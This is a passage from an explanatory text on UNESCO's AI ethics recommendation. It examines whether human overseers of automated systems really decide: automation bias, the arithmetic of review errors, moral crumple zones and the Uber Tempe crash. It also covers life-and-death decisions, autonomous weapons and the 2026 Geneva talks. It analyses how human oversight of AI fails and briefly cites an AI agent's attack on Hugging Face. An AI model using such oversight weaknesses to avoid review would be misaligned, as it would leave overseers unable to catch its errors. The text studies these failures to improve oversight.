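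The proposal would make the company responsible, which is enough to satisfy paragraph 35. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge to be criminally liable, because he thinks AI companies are too wealthy for fines to hurt them. Neither version would cover a company that took every reasonable step but whose agent still did serious harm. The victims would need a rule that made the company pay even when it was not at fault, and the recommendations that Bot Mutiny quotes do not include one.

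## Whether the person who oversees the system really decides

An organisation that has to show it took reasonable steps will often begin by pointing out that a person was watching the system. Paragraph 35 of UNESCO's Recommendation also relies on human oversight. If a caseworker is in a position to catch the model's mistakes before they take effect, the decision about Marta's payment is partly the caseworker's, and Marta has someone to question about it. Otherwise, the caseworker is only signing off on the model's decision.

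### What an overseer needs

Suppose the benefits agency uses the approval arrangement, in which no payment stops until a caseworker approves the notice. The caseworker needs more information than the score of 0.94, which doesn't show that an employer has filed the same wages twice. She has to see the wage records behind the score and Marta's payslips. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers see the system's confidence, the factors behind its output and its limits when they decide. She also needs competence, and the same work recommends training people on cases that the system got wrong.

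The caseworker also needs time. If she has 300 notices to clear in a seven-hour shift, she has 84 seconds for each, which is enough to read a score but hardly enough to compare payslips with wage records. She can't find a mistake in a payslip she has no time to open, whether or not time pressure also makes her more likely to defer to the system. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports that researchers disagree about whether time pressure in itself makes people defer to machines.

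She must also have the authority to refuse, which means she knows that she may reject a notice and that the payment continues if she does. Refusing must not harm her. If her manager counts notices cleared per hour, and a rejection takes ten minutes to write up while an approval takes one click, every rejection makes her look slow. She may also expect to get in trouble for wrongly continuing a payment, but not for approving a wrongful stop that the model proposed. The supplier can provide some of the information she needs, but the agency controls her working conditions.

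### Tracking and tracing

Governments and campaigners who debate autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control" over them but do not agree on what it requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a definition that also covers civilian systems. They first argue that being present is not the same as having control, because a person can be "in the loop" and only push a button by reflex when a light comes on.

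Their definition adapts a theory of ordinary human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. A phobia may keep the process from responding to reasons, and if she was brainwashed, the process is not her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these requirements into two conditions, both necessary, that apply to a machine and the people around it.

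*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. One example of a system that fails to do this is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

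The benefits model has a similar fault. The agency's reason for stopping a payment is that the household earns too much, but the model responds to the wage records. For most households the records match actual earnings, so the model appears to track earnings until an employer files twice. The agency presumably also has a reason not to make people homeless, and the model doesn't respond to that reason. Tracking doesn't have to be perfect, and how reliable it must be depends on what the system is for.

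*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both its capabilities and possible effects and the fact that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This case doesn't meet the requirement, because the necessary understanding is split between the two groups.

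This could easily happen at the benefits agency. The supplier's engineers may know that the model can't tell a duplicate filing from a pay rise, but regard wrongful stops as the agency's problem. The head of payments may know that complaints will reach her, but believe the software screens out duplicates. Adding a caseworker to approve the notices doesn't solve this, because she may not understand the model and may not consider herself responsible for its mistakes. A meeting where the engineers explain the model's limits to the head of payments would help more.

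Neither condition requires a person to decide each case. An overnight run that stops payments without review could therefore be under meaningful human control, while a queue of cases that a caseworker approves without reading might not be. An agency can also improve tracking without changing the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes if the cars can't deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, the agency could remove duplicate records before the model processes them.

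The definition is lenient because it counts a person who is only "in the position to understand" the system, so a head of payments who left the test report unread might satisfy it. This leniency is reasonable for deciding whom to blame, but meeting the definition would not have saved Marta's payment. Meaningful control also does not make a system good. An agency that used the model because it wrongly stopped many payments would still have meaningful control over it.

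### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and it leads to two kinds of error. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she approves a stop that the payslips on her screen contradict. She makes an error of omission if she misses a problem because the software didn't flag it.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites studies in which experts as well as laypeople made such errors, even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Police officers in London, for example, thought that a live facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. The *International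 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. This suggests that officials may miss more errors if approving a notice takes one click and rejecting it takes ten minutes.

People also reject advice they should accept. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment with one sample from the US Military Academy at West Point and another from the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Automation bias was below 10% in each group, although the design could only detect errors of commission. American judges often override risk scores too, and Green reports that they tend to do so to detain defendants whom the tool would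 release. In several studies, judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

The laboratory evidence may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the tasks and earn more by finishing quickly. When experts did work that resembled their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. That is encouraging for caseworkers, who are experts with a stake in the result, but a caseworker who has to clear 300 notices in a shift has incentives closer to those of the online workers.

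### When a person and an AI system do worse together

A reviewer can correct the machine in some cases and make its output worse in others, so the net effect matters. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI system alone, and the two together. The paper expressed the differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g.

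On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI system, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, but where the AI system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone by 0.54.

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the system's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

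The technology in these experiments is now out of date. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so they probably now outperform people at more tasks, and in the experiments human involvement did harm on tasks where the AI was better. If the benefits agency adopted the model because it makes fewer mistakes than the agency's caseworkers, then by the agency's own account its task is one of these.

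### The arithmetic of review

For a yes-or-no decision, the effect of a reviewer is easy to calculate, because overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. Suppose the system errs at rate e. The reviewer catches a share d of its errors and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct outputs. The final error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

where the first term is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. Take the invented system from the earlier comparison, which gets 4% of cases wrong, and a caseworker who catches half its errors and wrongly overrides only 3% of its correct outputs. The result is 0.02 + 0.0288, so the error rate rises from 4% to 4.88%. In 10,000 cases she repairs 200 decisions and spoils 288.

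She does damage despite a low f because there are 24 correct outputs for every wrong one. Review reduces errors only if

d / f > (1 − e) / e

If a system errs in 4% of cases, a reviewer must be more than 24 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one for most of her overrides to fall on wrong outputs. That threshold is 9 times at an error rate of 10% and 99 times at 1%, so her job gets harder as the system becomes more accurate.

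Telling her to ignore the model and decide everything herself doesn't help either. The error rate would then be her own, which was 6% in the earlier comparison. She can improve on the model only if she knows when it is more likely to be wrong than she is.

One way to help the caseworker is to have her check only the 1,000 proposed stops, the option from the earlier comparison. Suppose 300 of the model's 400 errors are among them. The table compares her results when she reviews everything and when she reviews only the proposed stops, with d and f unchanged.

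| | All outputs | Proposed stops only |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Model errors among them | 400 | 300 |
| Errors she repairs | 200 | 150 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 288 | 21 |
| Wrong decisions left in all 10,000 cases | 488 | 271 |

Review now removes almost a third of the errors with a tenth of the work. The 21 errors she adds are also milder than the 150 she corrects. Each one she adds lets a household keep money it should have lost, while each one she corrects would have left a household without money it was owed. The formula counts both kinds equally.

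An agency will miss this if it measures only how often staff disagree with the model. Green found several guidance documents warning that a decision should count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The caseworker who reviews everything overrides nearly 5% of the outputs, which looks like real scrutiny, but most of her overrides are mistakes.

### Feeling responsible

Oversight is also meant to keep somebody responsible. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether overseers feel responsible, using a simulated delivery drone. 274 people watched videos of ten flights that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out unsafe actions, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. The right action was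 always available in the first nine flights. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that everybody experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and also felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash. The other three groups did not differ in how responsible they felt. Accuracy improved only in the group with one action, so removing the choice reduced crashes but weakened people's sense of responsibility, while narrowing it to two actions did neither.

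The participants were not drone operators, and no real drone could crash. Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible, although the participants who were given only one action seem to have judged their position quite accurately. They could reject that action, but doing so couldn't save the drone, and across all groups people rejected every action offered in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues regard such an option to reject as a pseudo-choice. An office can also create a pseudo-choice, for instance by letting a caseworker reject a stop notice only by sending the file back to the model that proposed it.

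### How oversight rules can protect a bad system

Ben Green's main concern is what a weak safeguard allows institutions to do. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or adopted laws, and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. (His survey predates the final version of the EU's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems.)

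An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Giving the overseer discretion often makes decisions worse, for the reasons above. None of the policies that demand meaningful involvement defines it, though they usually ask for things like an overseer who understands the algorithm and doesn't rely on it. Green thinks these requirements either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to meet.

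Green argues that the oversight rules themselves then do harm, because they make a poor system seem safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to consult it. He adds that if the court doubted the tool's accuracy, it should have questioned whether judges ought to see the score.

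Oversight rules also let an institution claim credit for a system while avoiding blame for it. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as a "second opinion" subject to human review. The benefits agency could do the same by advertising the model's low error rate to the finance ministry and telling Marta that a caseworker approved her notice.

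Green also argues that even perfect overseers would be a problem, because they would make it harder to oppose a system that is unjust in itself, such as one that expands police surveillance. This is a good reason to ask first whether a tool should exist. The argument matters less for the benefits model, since few people object to an agency checking whether incomes are below a limit.

### The moral crumple zone

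Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that in automated systems, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation. The title reverses the role of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and managers had ignored a recurring blockage in the filters.

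Elish's most recent case is the crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Uber's software was driving, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* summarises the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The driver was looking down towards her phone, and according to Fortune (2019) she was watching a video.

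Elish recounts that within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Other people's decisions became known more slowly. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's software drove. The newsletter item *Blind Spot* reports that Uber had also disabled its own software's emergency braking, which tended to behave erratically. Less than five months before the crash, Fortune reported, the company had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and the unit that ran the tests had no formal safety plan.

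According to Smart Cities Dive, the software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. *Blind Spot* reports that it alerted the driver a second later. At 40 miles an hour, the car was then less than four metres from Herzberg.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

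The Uber safety driver fits Elish's idea only in part. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information, but she could have looked up and braked at any moment, so she deserves some of the blame. Still, Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that usually needed no help, and decades of research on pilots had shown that people do this badly. A company that knows this and removes the second operator shares responsibility for what the remaining one misses.

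Elish expects crumple zones mainly after widely publicized accidents. Her counterexample is the Therac-25 radiation machine, where the press reported the overdoses only after months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer. An ombudsman who looks into Marta's case months later may therefore judge it more fairly than the first newspaper to report it. But the ombudsman may not know to question the manager who set the quota, because the records may name only the caseworker who approved the notice in 84 seconds.

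### Making oversight work

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this evidence and reply that the problem is poorly designed oversight. Having people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's advice reduces over-reliance, according to both Green and *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Explanations are less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can make people rely on a machine more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A note that the same employer filed the same amount twice in March would meet that condition because the caseworker can check it in seconds, whereas a list of 200 weighted factors would not.

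Some evidence also comes from real offices. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that helps them decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Such a rule could reduce f in the formula by discouraging careless overrides, but it could also reduce d by discouraging justified ones. Green wants researchers to test this kind of rule.

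Other proposals rest more on argument than on data. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends that hospitals maintain pathologists' skill in reading slides, because a pathologist who no longer reads them may not recognise a wrong result. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging an AI system they knew to be right most of the time, concludes that giving them meaningful help is not trivial. Better design also costs money, because a caseworker who decides before she sees the score has to work through the whole file, so the agency saves little on the cases she reviews.

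By sampling, the agency could at least find out whether its reviewers help. Besides having staff decide random files from scratch, it could mix notices it knows are wrong into the ordinary queue. If it added three a day for 20 working days and the caseworker caught 30 of the 60, it could estimate d at 50%, give or take about 13 percentage points. To estimate f, it would also have to recheck a sample of her overrides. These checks wouldn't protect Marta in the month her payment stops, but without them the agency can't know whether the approval queue reduces errors or adds to them.

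Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that any planned human review improves the results. The public would then have to review and approve this justification, a stronger role than the "inclusive public oversight" in UNESCO's paragraph 35. For decisions that need little discretion, Green would rely mainly on a trustworthy algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. If a decision needs discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, he would have people decide alone.

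Green's design moves the question of who really decides from the caseworker to the people who chose the system, who have more power to change it. Honest officials writing the report it calls for on Robodebt would have had to describe income averaging, which the proposal to Cabinet left out. But Green gives no results from using the design, and an agency determined to save money can write a persuasive report about a bad system.

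Reviewing every decision an AI agent makes is rarely practical. An overseer who spent ten seconds on each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face would have needed about 49 hours without a break. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that existing models of oversight assume a person receives a classifier's output. A person overseeing an agent makes her main decisions earlier, when she chooses which systems it may access and which steps need approval. At the benefits agency, the agent might compare wage records all weekend without asking anyone, but a letter to Marta's landlord would wait until a caseworker read it on Monday.

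## Life-and-death and irreversible decisions

The letter to Marta's landlord can wait until Monday because little will go wrong over the weekend. Other decisions must be made in seconds, and some of them determine whether a person lives or dies. In the last sentence of paragraph 36, UNESCO's member states advise that, as a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems, but this advice is hard to apply when there are only seconds to decide.

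### Decisions without an appeal

In the earlier comparison, the more accurate system left more mistakes in place because appeals corrected a smaller share of them. Nobody can correct a fatal error, so only the error rates matter, and a system that is wrong in 4% of cases is better than people who are wrong in 6%. The fact that death is irreversible is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer human decisions.

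Irreversibility limits how an institution can find out whether a person or an AI system should decide. A benefits agency can start using a model, discover its faults from complaints and repay the people it has harmed. A hospital that did the same would discover the faults when patients died, so it needs good evidence before it starts. Delay is also more useful when one option can't be reversed. A surgeon who isn't sure can order another scan. Engineers can also program a system to pause for human review, but it will do so only in cases it flags as uncertain.

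Another argument for the rule is that whoever takes a life owes it to the victim to have made that decision personally. Many people believe this, and if they are right, a machine shouldn't make the decision even if it is more accurate than a person. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons is over this claim.

"As a rule" allows exceptions, but the Recommendation doesn't list any or give a procedure for granting them. If the phrase only means "usually", a government can exempt any weapon by calling it an unusual case. It makes more sense to read the phrase as a burden of proof. Anyone who wants to cede such a decision would then have to show that doing so protects lives, and lower staff costs would not be enough.

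"Life and death decisions" is vague too. The phrase covers shooting someone, but also sending the only free ambulance to one of two callers. A model that schedules cancer screening also affects who dies, by slightly changing the risk of death for thousands of people. The member states can hardly have meant to rule out such a model, since elsewhere in the text they encourage the use of AI in health care.

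### Defibrillators, brakes and missile defence

When someone's heart stops, the chance of survival drops by roughly 7 to 10% with every minute that passes without a shock or chest compressions. An automated defibrillator analyses the heart's rhythm and determines whether a shock would help. On many models, a bystander then presses a button to deliver it. The bystander adds no medical judgement, because they can't read the rhythm and the device blocks shocks the patient doesn't need. Their role is to make sure that nobody is touching the patient. If "final human determination" only required a human to make the last movement, pressing the button would satisfy it.

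An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart without anyone triggering it. Cardiologists program it beforehand with the heart rate at which it should act and the time it should wait. *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (2012), by Arthur Moss and colleagues, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three sets of settings. The conventional settings treated a heart rate of 170 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds. One alternative did nothing below 200 beats, and patients with that setting had a 79% lower risk of unnecessary treatment and a 55% lower risk of dying than those with the conventional settings. Doctors had ceded the individual shocks to the device in all three groups, so the difference came from the settings people had chosen.

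Automatic emergency braking, the kind Uber had switched off in Tempe, reacts faster than any driver. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers almost 14 metres a second and needs about 12 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on. If a child steps out 18 metres ahead, a driver who takes one second to react is still doing about 40 kilometres an hour when the car reaches the child, while software that reacts in 0.3 seconds stops the car with nearly two metres to spare. Braking for a false alarm can cause a collision from behind, but that is usually the smaller harm.

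Missile defence is the hardest of these cases. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) mentions air and missile defence systems among the forms of autonomous weapons. A missile travelling at twice the speed of sound and first detected 20 kilometres from a ship arrives in under 30 seconds. If several come at once, the crew can't examine each one, so an officer may set the system to fire automatically while she expects an attack. When the system identifies its target correctly, it destroys a missile without killing anyone.

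Air defence systems can also misidentify aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The crew that fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide and accepted the system's classification of the plane as a missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised the largely automatic operation of the batteries and the training that taught crews to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms. An exception that is justified under heavy fire may therefore stop being justified when many friendly planes are flying, and somebody has to notice the change and withdraw the exception.

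### Policies that people set in advance

In each of these cases a person decided something beforehand. Whether that counts as a human decision about the individual who lives or dies depends on what the person would have wanted to know at the time.

The cardiologist knows the patient, who has agreed to the implant, and if she could watch his heart all day, she would want the device to act as she programmed it. The engineers who design a braking system don't know who will step into the road, but hardly any fact about a pedestrian would be a reason not to brake. For the officer on the ship, almost everything depends on whether the object is a missile. If the system can reliably identify missiles, her decision in advance serves most of the purpose of a decision on the spot.

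An order to attack anyone carrying a rifle in a certain valley this week is also a policy set in advance. But the commander would want to know whether the man with the rifle is a soldier, a shepherd, or a soldier trying to surrender, because the laws of war protect the shepherd and the surrendering soldier. A weapon that can't distinguish between them will apply the order to people the commander would have spared. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call this a lack of tracking. Writing the order more carefully helps only if the weapon can detect the differences the order describes.

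An exception is therefore justified only if people would die waiting for a human decision and the decision left to the machine is narrow enough for it to handle. Automatic braking and defibrillators meet that standard. Missile defence meets it in some conditions, but a weapon that seeks out and attacks people does not.

### Dignity, blame and unpredictability

Once someone activates a lethal autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets by comparing sensor data with a stored description. The operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

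In 2013, Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked governments for national moratoriums on autonomous weapons. In his report to the Human Rights Council, he argued that a human being should make the decision to use lethal force and so take responsibility for each life lost. He thought machines should not have this power because they lack morality and cannot die. In a 2016 essay, *Autonomous weapons systems: living a dignified life and dying a dignified death*, he connected the argument to dignity, arguing that such a weapon treats its target as data and leaves the target no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity.

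The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion from law in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). The law forbids arbitrary killing, and Asaro argued that a killing is arbitrary unless somebody has considered whether it is justified in the circumstances, much as a court must consider a case before it punishes. He saw this as a human judgement, so he thought nobody could legitimately delegate it to an automated process, however accurate.

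Critics of the dignity argument, including the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, doubt that it matters much to victims whether a human or a machine kills them. Soldiers under artillery fire can't appeal to a gunner 20 kilometres away either. This is a serious problem for Heyns's point about the victim's appeal. Asaro's version withstands the objection better, because a person did decide to shell those soldiers. It also explains what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, which use no AI but kill whoever steps on them, and which most states have banned.

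Robert Sparrow raised a separate objection in 2007, about blame. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told diplomats in Geneva that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, puts more weight on the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. It contrasts them with a bullet, whose path is distinct and predictable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC (2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as a tank or an incoming missile. ICRC official Cordula Droege said in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons.

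The detailed proposal would leave missile defence legal, and is less absolute than the ICRC's language sometimes is. In a 2025 speech, *Preserving human control over the use of force*, the ICRC's president asked states to ensure that humans retain control of life and death decisions "whatever the context". The detailed proposal is easier to defend because it distinguishes attacks on people from attacks on objects, and the facts a machine tends to miss matter most when the target is a person.

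### Fewer civilian deaths, and faster armies

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks autonomous weapons could save civilians. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) starts from soldiers' misconduct. In a US Army survey in Iraq, about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, and it has no urge to avenge a friend's death. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any planned attack that broke the laws of war. He expected robots to outdo soldiers only in narrow missions, and to work alongside them. Heyns conceded part of Arkin's case in 2013, accepting that robots would not act out of panic or revenge.

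If Arkin is right, an absolute ban would keep the decision to kill with humans but lead to more civilian deaths, which is hard to justify. But he was describing machines that did not exist, and some of their advantages don't depend on autonomy. For example, the pilot of a remotely controlled drone is not in danger either and has no need to shoot first. An army could also use the governor to veto attacks that people propose, without letting software start one. Ceding the decision not to kill is much less troubling, because a person can reconsider a vetoed strike.

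A lower death toll per attack might also mean more attacks. If each attack kills half as many civilians, but an army that risks no soldiers attacks three times as often, civilian deaths rise by half.

The military case for autonomous weapons is mostly about speed. An army that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't. Jamming can also cut the link between a drone and its pilot in the last seconds of an attack. The case is convincing for missile defence but weaker for attacks on people, because the attacker usually chooses when to strike and could have checked the target first.

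Speed also weakens human approval in armies that still require it. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, describes heavy American use of AI-based targeting and reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in Iran on the first day of the war. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, about as long as Marta's caseworker has for a stop notice. Several teams can work at once, and officers may have checked some targets long before, so the average doesn't prove that nobody reviewed them. Still, requiring a person to approve every strike achieves little if the approvals come at that pace.

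It is unclear whether fully autonomous weapons have already killed people. The Los Angeles Times quotes activists who say drones that strike independently are in use. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who see no evidence of this yet.

### What the non-binding texts on weapons reserve

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and similar arms. In 2019 its member states endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines, which is very close to what UNESCO's members adopted two years later. Another calls for a responsible chain of human command. A third states that human involvement "may take various forms",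 and none of the eleven requires a person to choose or approve the target. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that a 2021 review conference could agree on little more than recognising the same principles again.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, says that military AI should operate within a responsible human chain of command. It also says that states should train personnel to resist automation bias, and that they should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers far more than weapons, but it too leaves open whether a human decides on each individual attack. Its first version, from February 2023, also asked states to keep human control over the use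 of nuclear weapons, but the final version, from November, omits this request.

That commitment reappeared a year later, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that China's official summary included a similar statement.

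Here the limit applies to the decision itself, without the qualifier "as a rule". Software is still allowed to detect missiles and advise the president, so a false warning could mislead the person who decides. But people have caught such warnings, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported an alarm for five American missiles as false, partly because he doubted that a real attack would begin with so few. A country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack also loses much less by waiting than a ship with a missile 30 seconds away.

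In late 2025 the UN General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The large majority means little, because six of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. The resolution covers much more machinery than the sentence from Lima does, so the American vote doesn't show that Washington wants software to launch missiles.

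Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported more vaguely that Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent's version also covers conventional weapons, but a person can be "involved" without making the decision, as when someone presses the button on a defibrillator after the device has determined that a shock is needed.

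### What the Geneva talks produced

Since 2023, a group of government experts in Geneva had been drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, without settling whether it would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others had the text weakened, and the final version omits earlier references to ethics, predictability, explainability and traceability.

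Cutting ethics from the text removes its basis for Heyns's objection and leaves only the question of whether a weapon can comply with the laws of war. Cutting traceability makes it harder to find out afterwards who was responsible.

Delegates also argued over the order of the words "human", "judgement" and "control". Earlier drafts, including the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The later wording was "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly describes the control. In a United Nations transcript, Greece prefers the original but accepts the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey put on record that the words create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human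 control at every phase. That reading protects missile defence, but it would also protect much that campaigners want to ban.

In October a committee of the General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons. The vote was similar in 2023, when the committee's first resolution on these weapons passed by 164 to 5, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. But the United States voted against the new resolution and not the 2023 one, which only asked for a report.

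The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, which it could do because all 128 parties had to agree.

| Participant | Position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Around 100 states | Legally binding rules, soon | Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* |
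| Russia | Against binding rules; obstructed the procedure | The Straits Times |
| United States | Against binding rules; wanted five years to draft a non-binding text | The Straits Times |
| Israel | Against binding rules | ABC Color |
| China | Abstained in October; open to a new protocol in November | Antena 3 |
| Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | A non-binding agreement | Antena 3 |

Reports conflict about France and Germany. Antena 3 says they preferred a non-binding agreement, while IBTimes UK, relaying the American broadcaster NPR, says they wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* describes France as promoting a mixture of the two, which may explain the conflicting reports about its position.

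On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). She is right that the parties had never before agreed to write an instrument. But because consensus is required, Russia and the United States will have the same veto in 2028 that they had in 2026. Supporters of a ban could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, but the countries that build most autonomous weapons could then stay out.

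### Health care

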